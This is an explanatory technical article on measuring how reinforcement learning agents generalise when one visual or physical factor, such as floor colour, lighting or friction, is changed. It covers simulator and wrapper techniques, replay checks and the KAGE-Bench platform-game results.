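# Testing how learned agents generalise by changing one visual or physical factor at a time

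## What does it mean to change one factor and hold the rest fixed?

Single-factor testing is a way to study how a learned agent behaves when its environment differs from the one it was trained in. In this field, an agent is a program that chooses actions in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot's workspace, and a learned agent has learned how to choose them from experience or examples. After training, a researcher changes one property of the environment, such as the floor's colour or friction, keeps everything else the same, and measures how well the agent still performs. A property that the researcher can set separately is a *factor of variation*, or factor. Setting a factor to a chosen value while the others stay fixed is an *intervention*.

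Changing one factor and holding the rest fixed is a controlled experiment. Suppose two batches of runs differ only in floor colour, and the success rate (the share of runs in which the agent completes its task) is 90% in one batch and 40% in the other. Unless the difference is due to chance, the change of colour caused it. The older game and robotics benchmarks gave no such information. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that those benchmarks tested agents in exactly the environment they were trained in, and that agents that did well there often did badly after slight adjustments. Researchers call any difference between training and testing conditions a *distribution shift*, and performance under new conditions, without further training in them, *zero-shot generalisation*.

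A fall in performance can imply different things about the agent, depending on which part of the environment the factor alters. A new floor colour changes the camera image, whereas a change in friction affects what happens when the wheels turn, so the old way of driving may no longer be right. Reinforcement learning has separate terms for these two kinds of change.

### Agents, environments and returns

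Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. For example, a small wheeled robot in a simulated room might have to reach a marked spot. At each time step t, the simulator is in a *latent state* s_t, which is the true positions and speeds of everything in the room. The agent receives an observation o_t, such as a camera image, and picks an action a_t, which is a command to the motors. It then receives a reward r_t, and the simulator moves to the next state. The *policy* π(a | o) is the learned rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation. An episode is one run from start to finish.

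The *return* is the total reward of an episode. Many studies discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + …

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that earns a single reward of 1 on reaching its goal. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the return is 0.86 if the agent arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so discounting favours reaching the goal sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return.

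If the observation shows the whole latent state, the environment is a *Markov decision process*, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A camera seldom shows the whole state. Murphy gives the example of an image of a door, which could come from many places in a building, each requiring a different action. Such an environment is a *partially observed* Markov decision process. It is defined by its possible states, actions and observations, together with four rules: where episodes start, what the agent observes in each state, how states follow one another, and what earns reward.

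### Where a factor can act

To describe a whole family of environments, one adds a vector c that holds the value of every factor, for instance c = (floor colour, friction, goal position). The literature calls c the context and the family a *contextual* Markov decision process. In Kirk and colleagues' definition c takes its value at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end, and each value of c picks out one environment. Any of the four rules may depend on it:

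- the starting state, with probability ρ(s_0 | c)
- the observation function, O(o_t | s_t, c), which in a simulator is usually the renderer
- the dynamics, T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, c)
- the reward, R(s_t, a_t, c)

An intervention on factor i changes only the i-th entry of the vector c = (c_1, …, c_i, …, c_n). Kirk and colleagues use driving to illustrate the four places a factor can act. The destination sets the reward, the city affects the starting state, weather and daylight act on the observation function, and the road surface acts on the dynamics. One everyday word can cover more than one of these effects. Rain, for example, reduces both visibility and tyre grip, so a simulator with a single "rain" switch would change the observation function and the dynamics together.

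Changing a factor that affects only the observation function leaves the task's states, transitions and rewards unchanged, so the best action in any latent state stays the same. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, build on this to require that a benchmark have one policy that is optimal in every training and test environment. Random wall textures meet this requirement, as does the platform game of Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, whose paired tests alter only the rendering. The requirement also includes giving the agent the information it needs to choose well. Turning the lights off entirely leaves the latent task unchanged, but no policy that relies on a camera can be expected to perform it.

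Irpan and Song consider physics tasks in which only the starting state is random, and note that the policy that is best across all starting states is also best from each one. Changing the starting state can still change the attainable return, because a robot that starts farther from its goal takes longer to arrive however well it drives.

Changes to the dynamics or the reward can reverse the right action. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) show this in *Contextualize Me* with a toy environment of three states. In the first version, an action leads to a state worth 10 and is the best choice. In the second, the same action leads to a state worth 1. In the third, it leads to the same state as in the first version, but that state is now worth only 1. An agent that observes only its starting state has the same information in all three versions, so it cannot choose well in all of them. More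 generally, Benjamins and colleagues derive that an optimal policy for the whole family is guaranteed to exist only if the policy receives c along with the state. The benchmark in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) includes an extreme example, a factor that flips the effect of the agent's actions, so that the control rule for one setting is typically incompatible with the rule for the other.

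A policy with memory can infer hidden friction from how the robot responded to earlier commands. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) studies agents that infer hidden dynamics from their history in this way. When the reward changes, the usual remedy is to give the policy some indication of the goal.

A policy's score can fall because the changed setting makes the task impossible. When friction drops almost to zero and the wheels spin in place, for example, the success rate may go from 90% to zero although no policy could have done better. Benjamins and colleagues therefore propose measuring the *optimality gap*, which is the return of the best possible policy in each setting minus the return of the tested policy, averaged over settings. In the spinning-wheels case, the difference would be zero. The best possible return is rarely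 known, so they approximate it by training a specialist agent on each setting separately. If a specialist falls short of the best possible return, the tested policy looks better than it is.

The published evidence covers some kinds of change better than others. Of the 55 environments in Kirk and colleagues' survey, 42 allow the starting state to vary, 29 the observation function, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Ten vary only the observation function, and one varies only the dynamics. Kirk and colleagues say this is mostly because altering a renderer or rearranging objects takes less work than building a physics engine with adjustable parameters.

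### The generalisation gap

The usual summary of such a test is the *generalisation gap*. With J_train(π) for the policy's average return over the training settings and J_test(π) for its average over the test settings,

GenGap(π) = J_train(π) − J_test(π).

The same subtraction works for success rates. Kirk and colleagues warn that the gap means little on its own, because a policy that acts at random is likely to get a gap of zero. Three invented agents illustrate this problem, and also show that the gap in points and the gap as a percentage of the training score can rank agents differently.

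| Agent | Success in training conditions | Success in test conditions | Gap in points | Gap as a percentage of the training score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 30 | 33% |
| B | 40% | 20% | 20 | 50% |
| C | 2% | 2% | 0 | 0% |

Agent A generalises worst when the drop in score is measured in points, and agent B does when it is measured as a percentage. Agent C generalises best by both measures but is useless. Agent A would still be the best choice of the three for the test conditions.

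Agents like C occur in real benchmarks. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) reports that in some of its games the gap is relatively small only because the agent plays badly in both conditions. Cherepanov and colleagues make the same observation about gaps in return.

The training and test scores may also not be comparable. If the test settings are easier, the gap shrinks even if the agent generalises no better. Percentage gaps can also mislead when returns are negative. A fall from −100 to −150 is a gap of 50 points, but dividing it by the training score gives −50%, which looks like an improvement. Cobbe and colleagues avoid this when they average over games by rescaling each return to (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min), with constants chosen so that results nearly always lie between 0 and 1.

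Kirk and colleagues recommend test performance as the main measure, with the generalisation gap as a supplement. They defend the gap on the grounds that benchmark tasks are often quite unlike the eventual application, so a user who wants few surprises might prefer an agent with a somewhat lower test score and a much smaller gap. That preference makes sense only if a small gap under one distribution shift predicts a small gap under another, which needs separate evidence.

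### Which settings to train on and which to test on

A gap also depends on how far the test settings lie from the training settings. The mildest test draws both from the same distribution. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) does this with two sets of settings that don't overlap. For example, if training used twenty friction values picked at random between 0.4 and 0.8, the test would use new values picked in the same way. Failure on such a test suggests that the agent memorised its training settings.

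Stricter tests use deliberately chosen settings. For example, the robot might train only on a red floor with friction 0.4 or 0.8 and on a blue floor with friction 0.8. Every other combination of floor colour and friction is then a different kind of test.

| Friction | Red floor | Blue floor | Green floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | training | new combination | new colour |
| 0.6 | interpolation | new combination, with interpolated friction | new colour, with interpolated friction |
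| 0.8 | training | training | new colour |
| 1.2 | extrapolation | extrapolation | extrapolation in both factors |

*Interpolation* means a value between those seen in training, and *extrapolation* a value beyond them. The words fit friction better than colour. Friction values have an order, whereas red, blue and green treated as mere labels have nothing in between, so for such a factor any unseen value counts as extrapolation. (A simulator that sets hue as a number on a scale would restore the order.)

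The cell with a blue floor and friction 0.4 combines two values that the robot met only separately in training. Blue floors always had good grip in training, so a policy that had learned to treat blue as a sign of grip would brake too late here. Changing one factor at a time from the red floor with friction 0.8 would not expose this error, because changing only the colour to blue or only the friction to 0.4 gives a cell that was in training. Kirk and colleagues call such a test *combinatorial interpolation*. In their example, friction and gravity each range between 0.5 and 1 in training, but only while the other stays at 1, and the test lowers both. They expect this test to be much harder for an agent trained this way than for one that had seen the two vary together.

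One proposed order of difficulty for the splits, from easiest to hardest, is interpolation along an ordered factor, new combinations that involve an unordered factor, extrapolation along an ordered factor, and a new value of an unordered factor. This order is an expectation more than a measured ranking, and it ignores whether a factor changes what the agent sees or the physics of the environment. For example, a green floor is a new value of an unordered factor but requires exactly the same driving as a red one, whereas friction slightly outside the training range may require different driving. This may be why benchmarks that train in a single setting and test in many mainly vary visual factors.

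Recent studies commonly report an agent's scores on more than one split. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, for example, samples 20 settings for training, 20 for testing within the training range and 20 for testing outside it, and averages ten episodes in each. Comparing the three scores shows whether an agent fails on anything new or only outside the training range.

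### Levels that come from a seed

Some benchmarks do not allow such a grid. The best known is Procgen, a set of 16 arcade-style games that Cobbe and colleagues built at OpenAI. A program generates each level from a *seed*, a number that starts a random process. In the standard test, an agent trains on 500 levels of a game, or 200 in the easier mode, and then plays levels from the full range of levels.

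In Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues tested whether agents memorise their training levels by training them on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game, and it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between performance on training levels and on unseen ones. In another experiment, the agents met the training levels in one fixed order and became competent at the first several levels in most games. Testing them with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

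We cannot tell from such results which property of a new level makes the agent fail. The seed determines the layout, the artwork, where objects are and when they appear, so two levels generally differ in all of these at once. Benjamins and colleagues note that the seed carries no meaning about the level it produces. No seed lies meaningfully between two others, so we cannot test interpolation or extrapolation across seeds. Kirk and colleagues argue that the experimenter's only real choice is how many seeds to use for training. To measure the effect of a particular factor, someone would have to label the generated levels or modify the generator to control that factor.

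Labelling is the weaker of the two remedies. If levels with many traffic lanes also tend to be longer, labels alone will not separate the effect of lanes from that of length. Tan, Wang and Wang (2023) used the other remedy in *C-Procgen*, rewriting the games to expose more than 200 adjustable parameters, such as the agent's speed and the size of the map. This adds about 10% to the simulation time per step. They also show that some levels from the original "easy" mode are harder than some from the "hard" mode. Cobbe and colleagues had already said that these difficulty labels describe the whole distribution of levels rather than each individual level. C-Procgen has no standard test protocol, and Tan and colleagues concede that studies that use different parameters will be hard to compare.

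Kirk and colleagues recommend combining generated levels with factors that the experimenter controls. They think that testing on unseen seeds should become standard throughout reinforcement learning, because it at least rules out the crudest memorisation, and they doubt that hand-made levels can supply enough variety. Obstacle Tower, a 3D game, generates its floor plans but lets the researcher set the visual features. MiniHack, a grid-based game, lets the researcher specify a level in a description language and fills in at random whatever the description omits. For the wheeled robot, the experimenter could generate a hundred rooms and run each of them twice, once with friction 0.8 and once with 0.4. Only the friction differs within each pair, and the average over the pairs no longer depends on the peculiarities of one room.

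## How are factors changed in simulators and wrappers?

To run the wheeled robot twice in the same room, once with friction 0.8 and once with 0.4, an experimenter has to change the number that the simulator uses for friction. A physics simulator loads a description of the scene, computes how everything in it moves, and renders a picture for the agent. The experimenter can edit the description before the simulator loads it, or edit the loaded scene directly. The experimenter can also leave the simulator unchanged and use a *wrapper*, which is code that edits what passes between the simulator and the agent. An *observation wrapper* edits only the observations.

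| Where the experimenter makes the change | What it can reach | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Scene file, before loading | Shapes, sizes, masses, friction, gravity, colours, lights, cameras | Anything the simulator does not model |
| Loaded scene | Colours, lights, cameras, friction, gravity, and masses after a recomputation | Sizes and number of objects |
| Observation wrapper | Any property of the finished image, such as hue, blur or noise | Positions of lights, objects outside the picture, friction, mass |
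| Action wrapper | Motor commands, for example by repeating or weakening them | The physics that turns a command into motion |

Some benchmarks control their factors through a settings file. The platform game by Cherepanov and colleagues reads 93 parameters from one such file, which has separate groups for backgrounds, colour filters, lighting and physics. A purely visual test therefore has to keep the physics parameters fixed. The robot benchmark THE COLOSSEUM also changes factors through scene settings, whereas HackAtari, a set of altered Atari games, edits the game's memory.

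### A hue shift in a wrapper

Gymnasium is the standard Python interface between reinforcement learning agents and their environments. It has two main functions. `reset(seed)` starts an episode and returns the first observation. `step(action)` carries out an action and returns the next observation, the reward, two flags for whether the episode has ended or run out of time, and a dictionary of extra information. A wrapper has the same two functions, so a program can use it in place of the environment. According to Gymnasium's *Observation Wrappers*, a programmer who wants to alter only observations needs to write one function, `observation()`, which runs on every observation that `reset` and `step` return.

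The example below uses CartPole, a task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Its latent state is four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. The ready-made wrapper `AddRenderObservation` supplies a picture alongside these numbers.

```
class HueShift(ObservationWrapper):
    init(env, degrees):
        store env and degrees

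    observation(obs):
        new = copy(obs)
        hsv = rgb_to_hsv(new["pixels"])
        hsv.hue = (hsv.hue + degrees) mod 360
        new["pixels"] = hsv_to_rgb(hsv)
        return new

make_env(degrees):
    env = make("CartPole-v1", render_mode="rgb_array")
    env = AddRenderObservation(env, render_only=False)
    return HueShift(env, degrees)

for seed in 0 … 99:
    for degrees in (0, 120):
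        env = make_env(degrees)
        obs, info = env.reset(seed=seed)
        total = 0
        repeat until terminated or truncated:
            action = policy(obs["pixels"])
            obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
            total = total + reward
        record(seed, degrees, total)
```

Each seed gives the cart and pole the same start in both conditions. A policy that picks its actions at random needs a seed of its own. The baseline also goes through the wrapper, with a shift of zero, so any rounding in the colour conversion affects both conditions alike. The policy receives only the pixels, and the four state numbers are there for the experimenter. (A single picture shows no speeds, so a real agent would usually get the last few pictures, which another wrapper can stack together.)

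A hue shift changes little in CartPole's image, because white, black and grey have no hue. The white background and black cart look the same, and almost the only visible change is that the tan pole turns green. An agent that copes with this shift may still fail on a new background.

A wrapper also has access to much less than the simulator does. It can darken every pixel, but to move a lamp it would need the shape and position of every surface the lamp shines on. It cannot show an object that was outside the camera's view, and it cannot alter friction, because the simulator has already moved everything by the time the wrapper runs. Action wrappers come somewhat closer to changing the physics. Gymnasium's *List of Wrappers* includes `StickyAction`, which repeats an action with a set probability. An action wrapper could also weaken the motor commands, which would make the wheeled robot sluggish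 but would not make it skid.

Some wrappers make the task harder for every possible policy, as turning off the lights does. `DelayObservation` delivers each observation a fixed number of steps late and returns zeros until the first one arrives, so even the best policy has to act on outdated information.

### Light and friction in a physics simulator

MuJoCo, a physics simulator that Google DeepMind maintains, stores a scene in two parts. The *model* describes the scene, including masses, friction, materials, lights and cameras, so it contains the factors. The *data* holds whatever changes as the simulation runs, mainly positions and speeds, so it includes the latent state.

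An experimenter usually writes the model as an XML file, which MuJoCo compiles. Gymnasium's own MuJoCo tasks accept a replacement file as an argument. For the wheeled robot, the lines for the lamp and the floor might be:

```
<light name="lamp" pos="0 0 4" dir="0 0 -1" diffuse="0.6 0.6 0.6"/>
<geom name="floor" type="plane" size="5 5 0.1" rgba="0.8 0.2 0.2 1"
      friction="0.8 0.005 0.0001" priority="1"/>
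```

The three `diffuse` values are the lamp's red, green and blue intensity. The first friction value is for sliding, and the other two are for spinning and rolling. The test then changes the lamp or the floor, never both:

```
baseline = {light: 0.6, friction: 0.8}

for seed in 0 … 99:
    for change in ({}, {light: 0.2}, {friction: 0.4}):
        c = baseline with change applied
        model = load("room.xml")
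        model.light("lamp").diffuse = (c.light, c.light, c.light)
        model.geom("floor").friction[0] = c.friction
        data = new_data(model)
        data.qpos = random_start(generator(seed))
        mj_forward(model, data)       # update everything that depends on position
        repeat until the episode ends:
            image = render(model, data)
            data.ctrl = policy(image)
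            mj_step(model, data)
        record(seed, change, success(data))
```

MuJoCo's physics is deterministic and takes no seed. The seed here serves the surrounding code, which picks the robot's starting position.

The entry `priority="1"` makes MuJoCo use the floor's own friction coefficient. By default, when two surfaces touch, MuJoCo uses the larger of their two coefficients, so if the wheels have the default value of 1, lowering the floor's value from 0.8 to 0.4 changes nothing. In Debian's *scene.xml*, a sample MuJoCo scene, a friction coefficient would have no effect between the ground and the capsule above it, because both have a contact type without friction.

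If an intervention does nothing, the generalisation gap is zero, which looks like perfect robustness. This can happen with visual factors too. A new material colour has no effect on an object that has its own colour, and a new texture does not appear until the program copies it to the graphics card. Changing the scale of a mesh (a shape made of many small triangles) in a compiled model also has no effect.

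Other edits take effect but damage the simulation. The general rule in MuJoCo's *Simulation* is that real-valued fields of a compiled model, such as friction and light colour, are safe to change, but whole numbers that define its structure are not. There are exceptions. The switch that turns a light on or off is a whole number but is safe to change. Mass is a real number, but MuJoCo precomputes other quantities from it, so the program must call `mj_setConst` after a change to update them. Object sizes are unsafe to edit after compilation.

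The *Changelog* (2026) of mjlab, a robot learning library built on MuJoCo, records that its developers removed the masses and positions of bodies from the properties that users could randomise, because changing them without the update "silently breaks physics". MuJoCo's developers recommend editing the scene's specification and compiling it again. The main reason to edit the compiled model instead is speed, which matters more in training, where thousands of scenes may need new values, than in a test that loads one setting per episode.

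### How a change leaks into other factors

Even an edit that works as intended can change more than one thing. Suppose a robot arm has to lift a box, and the experimenter doubles the box's width, depth and height. The gripper must open twice as wide, perhaps wider than it can. According to MuJoCo's *XML Reference*, the simulator infers masses from shapes unless the scene file specifies them, so the box becomes 8 times as heavy and 32 times as hard to set spinning. If its centre stays at the old height, its lower part starts inside the table, and the simulator pushes it out as the episode begins. By default, a 2D texture also stretches to cover the larger faces.

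When doubling a box's dimensions, the experimenter can also raise it clear of the floor, set its mass and fix the scale of its texture. The bigger box still needs a wider grip. Keeping the original mass also makes the box less dense, and its moment of inertia is still 4 times as large. Size cannot be changed alone, so the experimenter must choose which of the linked properties to hold fixed and report that choice.

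Changing the lighting can also change the shadows. Debian's sample scene has two overhead lamps, only one of which casts shadows. Brightening that lamp increases the contrast between shadow and lit ground, while brightening the other reduces it. Adding a lamp may give each object a second shadow, which an agent may mistake for an obstacle. Turning off a lamp's shadows separates the effect of brightness from that of shadow, but makes the picture less realistic. MuJoCo's built-in renderer draws reflections on only the first reflective object in the model, so making the floor shiny can remove reflections from another object.

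A global colour filter can alter the cues that define the task. Suppose the wheeled robot must reach a green pad and avoid a red one. A hue shift of 120 degrees turns red into green and green into blue, so a robot that follows the rule rewarded in training and heads for green drives onto the forbidden pad. Recolouring only the floor in the scene file would not change the pads' colours.

Changing an image's geometry can also remove cues. Cherepanov and colleagues trained an agent on randomly cropped and resized images, and it failed to learn their platform game. The same algorithm learned the game when they covered random patches with colour instead. They conclude that cropping disrupted the screen positions the agent needs to judge its distance from a cliff and time its jumps.

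The surrounding code can also interfere with a single-factor test in two ways. First, if a program uses one random generator for both floor colour and starting position, adding a draw for the colour shifts every later number, so the robot starts somewhere else. Separate generators prevent this. Second, the `NormalizeObservation` wrapper rescales observations by their running mean and variance, and by default it keeps updating both. If it is applied after a wrapper that brightens the image, it gradually cancels much of the brightening, so the agent seems more robust than it is. `NormalizeObservation` has a setting that freezes the mean and variance during evaluation.

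### Replaying the same actions

An experimenter can check whether a change is purely visual by replaying a fixed list of actions. Letting the policy act would not work, because it may respond to the new colours with different actions, which lead to different states. Cherepanov and colleagues make this route explicit for a policy without memory. In a setting c, the probability of action a in latent state s is

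π_c(a | s) = Σ_o π(a | o) · O(o | s, c),

where the sum runs over the observations that the state can produce. If c enters only the observation function O, it can affect the states only by changing the actions. Replaying the same actions from the same seed blocks that route, so the states must match at every step:

```
A = make_env(baseline)
B = make_env(changed)
for seed in 0 … 19:
    reset A and B with this seed
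    check that the pictures differ and the latent states are equal
    for action in recorded_actions[seed]:
        step A and B with this action
        check that latent states, rewards and end flags are equal
```

Comparing the pictures catches interventions that did nothing. For the hue-shift wrapper, the latent state is the four CartPole numbers, and the state check should pass easily. This check is more useful for edits inside a simulator. For example, an ornament added to the background may be solid without the experimenter realising. The replay reveals this only if something touches the ornament, so the recorded actions should include plenty of collisions and random movement.

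In MuJoCo, the comparison should use what the manual calls the integration state, which contains every input to the next step of the physics. It should be exact, because even a tiny numerical difference grows as the simulation runs, especially where objects touch. Both runs must use the same version of MuJoCo, which guarantees identical results only within one version and on one type of processor. According to MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026), a release in April 2026 began computing several contact points between touching objects by default, so an upgrade between two runs could change the physics on its own.

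Exact comparison is harder on graphics processors. *Reproducibility and Determinism*, a guide to Nvidia's robot simulator Isaac Lab, guarantees identical results for rigid bodies on the same hardware and version, but not for cloth or other soft bodies. Changing friction while the simulation runs can also alter the order of calculations, and the resulting rounding differences may grow. The guide strongly advises making such changes before the first step. It helps to replay the baseline first and compare the two runs. If they differ, exact equality is too strict a standard for that simulator, and their difference gives the noise level.

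A visual change that passes the replay check did not change the latent task, at least along the replayed paths. It may still have changed several visual factors at once, or hidden something the agent needs to see.

No physical change that matters can pass the replay check. After a change of friction, for example, the states differ as soon as the wheels push against the floor. For such a change, the experimenter can make other comparisons:

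- The two compiled models should differ only in the floor's friction. After a change of mass, they should differ only in the mass and the quantities computed from it.
- The starting states should be identical.
- Copying any state from one simulation into the other and rendering it should give the same picture. This reverses the replay check, because now the image has to match while the motion differs.
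- The motion should differ by about the right amount.

For the last comparison, basic physics gives the expected stopping distances. A block sliding at speed v stops after v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. At 2 metres per second, that is about 0.25 metres for a friction coefficient of 0.8 and 0.51 metres for 0.4. MuJoCo's contacts are slightly soft, so small deviations are normal, but equal distances would mean that the new friction value never took effect.

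### The cost of a sweep

The number of test batches is the number of factors, times the number of values for each, times the number of seeds. "Seeds" here means separately trained agents, because two training runs of the same method can generalise differently. Six factors with four new values each, plus one shared baseline, make 25 settings. Testing ten agents for 100 episodes of 500 steps in every setting takes 12.5 million simulation steps. That is about three and a half hours at 1,000 steps per second, or about 13 seconds at a million steps per second.

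Testing every combination of the same values takes far longer. Six factors with five values each, counting the baseline value, give 15,625 settings and 7.8 billion steps. This would take 90 days on the slower simulator and a little over two hours on the faster one. Without a fast simulator, researchers seldom have time to test more than one factor at a time plus a few chosen combinations.

Graphics processors speed up simulation by running thousands of copies of an environment at once. MuJoCo has had an official version for them, MuJoCo Warp, since February 2026. On an ordinary processor, parallel MuJoCo simulations can share one model if none of them changes it, but a sweep needs a separate model for each setting.

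Simulating the physics takes only part of the computing time, because the computer must also render images and run the policy, and during training it must update the policy too. The platform game of Cherepanov and colleagues runs at up to 33 million steps per second on one graphics processor, but training an agent on it runs at about 52,000. A sweep that tests finished agents avoids most of this computing time, whereas a study that trains new agents for every setting needs it each time.

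## Which visual changes break agents that learn from pixels?

KAGE-Bench tests visual factors in the platform game that Cherepanov and colleagues built for this purpose. The agent runs to the right over ground that rises and falls in ledges, and must jump to climb them. At each time step it receives one 128 by 128 pixel colour image and chooses among eight combinations of the left, right and jump buttons. An episode lasts 500 time steps. An ideal run covers a distance of about 500, and any distance of at least 490 counts as a success.

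The reward penalises jumping heavily. By default, the agent earns 0.2 for each unit of new ground. It loses 0.1 on every time step, 5 on each step without horizontal movement and 10 on each step when it presses jump. Covering the full distance is therefore worth about 50 before any jumps. The best trained agents have a return of about −10, which allows about six jump presses in the whole episode, so they have to see a ledge coming and jump at the right moment.

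The benchmark consists of 34 pairs of settings in six groups. In each pair, the researchers train an agent in one setting and test it in the other, which looks different but has the same physics and reward. Nearly every pair changes a single factor, but one exception turns the agent's character from a teal circle into a pink line, which changes both colour and shape. For each pair, Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten agents from different seeds for 25 million time steps, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The agents had no memory and saw only the current picture.

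### Why a visual change amounts to a change of policy

A background that passes the replay check does not change the physics. Cherepanov and colleagues prove that, for an agent without memory, changing only the picture has exactly the same effect as keeping the task as it is and replacing the policy. The new policy, which they call the *induced state policy*, is π_c(a | s), the probability from the replay check that the agent takes action a in latent state s under visual setting c.

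The proof follows a single time step. In latent state s_t, the renderer produces picture o_t with probability O(o_t | s_t, c), and the agent picks an action with probability π(a_t | o_t). Summing over all possible pictures gives action a the probability π_c(a | s_t). The next state depends only on s_t and a_t, through the dynamics T, which contain neither the picture nor c. The probability of a whole run is therefore

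P(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, …) = ρ(s_0) · π_c(a_0 | s_0) · T(s_1 | s_0, a_0) · π_c(a_1 | s_1) · …

An agent that read the latent state directly and followed π_c would produce the same run with the same probability. Anything that depends only on the run, such as return, distance or success, has the same distribution for both agents. For the return,

J(π; c) − J(π; c′) = J(π_c) − J(π_c′).

The left side compares one policy in two visual settings, and the right side compares two policies in one task.

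Suppose an agent facing a ledge jumps in time with probability 0.98 when the background is black and 0.30 when it is purple. If a level has six ledges and the agent gets one attempt at each, changing the background from black to purple reduces its chance of clearing them all from 89% (0.98⁶) to less than 0.1% (0.30⁶).

When the background stays the same throughout an episode but varies between episodes, π_c should be calculated for each background separately and the results then averaged, which is how Cherepanov and colleagues define performance over several settings. If half the episodes have a black background and half a purple one, the agent in this example clears all six ledges in about 44% of them. Averaging the two jump probabilities first gives 0.64, and 0.64⁶ is only about 7%. That figure is wrong because the background can't change from one ledge to the next within an episode.

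Agents with memory need a different formula. Such an agent may do different things in the same latent state, depending on which pictures came before, so no rule of the form π_c(a | s) can describe it. If the renderer draws each state in only one way, the agent's choice depends on the whole sequence of states and actions so far:

π_c(a_t | s_0, a_0, …, s_t) = π(a_t | picture of s_0, a_0, …, picture of s_t).

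The visual change still acts only through the agent's choices, because the physics has not changed. But memory can make its effects last. A flash of light that an agent without memory would misread for one time step may disturb an agent with memory for many steps. Memory can also help, since an agent might work out from a few failed jumps which purple pixels are ground.

The equivalence rules out harder physics as the cause of a gap, but it doesn't explain why an agent jumps late on purple or show whether any training method could prevent it.

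### What each group of changes did

The table gives the average success rates in each group. The last column is the fall in distance travelled, as a percentage of the distance in the training setting.

| Group | Pairs | Success in training setting | Success in test setting | Fall in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters over the whole picture | 9 | 83% | 11% | 12% |
| Light effects | 3 | 82% | 16% | 21% |
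| Colour of the platforms | 1 | 86% | 32% | 4% |
| Background | 10 | 90% | 42% | 30% |
| Distracting objects | 6 | 81% | 56% | 4% |
| Agent's appearance | 5 | 76% | 60% | 2% |

How much a background change harms an agent depends on the background it trained on. The average test success rate across the ten background pairs is 42%, but no single pair is close to that figure. In five pairs the agent trains on a plain black background, and its test success rate is between 1% and 7%, which makes these changes among the most harmful in the benchmark. Changing black to purple, for example, cut success from 90% to 7%. In the other five pairs the agent trains on pictures or on several colours, and its test success rate is between 65% and 98%. Changing one picture to another cut success from 94% to 85%. Averaged over these five pairs, success fell from 89% to 83%, a smaller loss than in any of the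 six groups.

Black may be an especially poor background to train on. The network receives each pixel as a number between 0 and 1, and black is 0, so a black background adds nothing to the signals in the first layer and the agent never has to learn to ignore it. Background pictures also scroll slowly by default as the agent runs, so even a single picture puts many patterns behind the ledges. Cherepanov and colleagues did not test either explanation.

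Training on three pictures instead of one removed the remaining drop in success on a new picture. With a skeleton as the agent's character, success in the training setting was 97% whether agents trained on one picture or three, but success on a new picture rose from 89% to 98%. With the default character, the three-picture agents scored 77% in training and 78% on the new picture. The gap between training and the new picture was smaller than for the one-picture agents, but the score on the new picture was below their 85% because several of the three-picture agents never learned the game. The skeleton results are better evidence that training on more pictures helps, but they cover only a few pictures.

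A distracting object's resemblance to the agent mattered more than its presence. Extra characters standing in the level had no measurable effect on success, even when they were skeletons like the agent (70% against 69%). When the skeletons followed the camera and so stayed in view, success fell from 70% to 48%. Seven drifting shapes with the agent's form and colour cut success from 75% to 6%. Some of that last loss may be unavoidable, since an agent that sees one picture at a time may not always be able to tell which of eight teal circles it controls.

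Changing the character itself had a milder effect. When a teal circle became pink, the agent still succeeded 85% of the time, down from 99%. Replacing a skeleton with a clown lowered the success rate by 5 points.

### Why an agent can travel far and still fail

Removing all colour from the picture reduced agents' average distance by only 13%, from 499 to 436, but reduced their success rate from 100% to 2%. The success threshold explains much of this contrast. An ideal run has about ten time steps to spare, so an agent that gets stuck against two ledges for ten steps each fails despite covering some 480 units.

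A success rate therefore exaggerates small delays, while an average distance hides them. With a threshold of 400, many of the colour-blind runs might have counted as successes. Cherepanov and colleagues defend 490 as representing near-complete traversal and say they did not tune it to make the gaps look larger. Whatever the threshold, distance and success together are more informative than either alone. Distance fell by 60% on a black-to-purple change, so those agents had lost much of their ability to move through the level, whereas on a change to greyscale they had lost only their timing.

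When the researchers randomly shifted the colours at every time step, the mean distance rose from 407 to 421 even though the success rate fell from 80% to 7%. The mean in the training setting is so low because some agents never learned the game. A success rate of 80% with a standard error of 13 points is what ten agents would give if eight always succeeded and two always failed. Many of the pairs include a rate of 90% with an error of 10 points, which fits nine agents that always succeed and one that always fails. The training rates in the table therefore reflect both how well trained agents play and how often training worked.

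### How much the success rates can bear

Cherepanov and colleagues tested each agent at intervals during training, about five times per run, and kept its highest score in each setting. The best test score may therefore come from a different point in training than the best training score. Someone deploying an agent could choose a version this way only if they already had access to the new conditions.

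They report the maximum because performance in the test setting does not rise steadily. It may peak early in one run and late in another, so any fixed stopping point would be arbitrary. They want to know whether this kind of agent can cope with a change at some point in its training, and the maximum gives an upper bound. This makes the severe failures more convincing, since even the best version of an agent succeeded only 1% of the time after a 180-degree hue shift.

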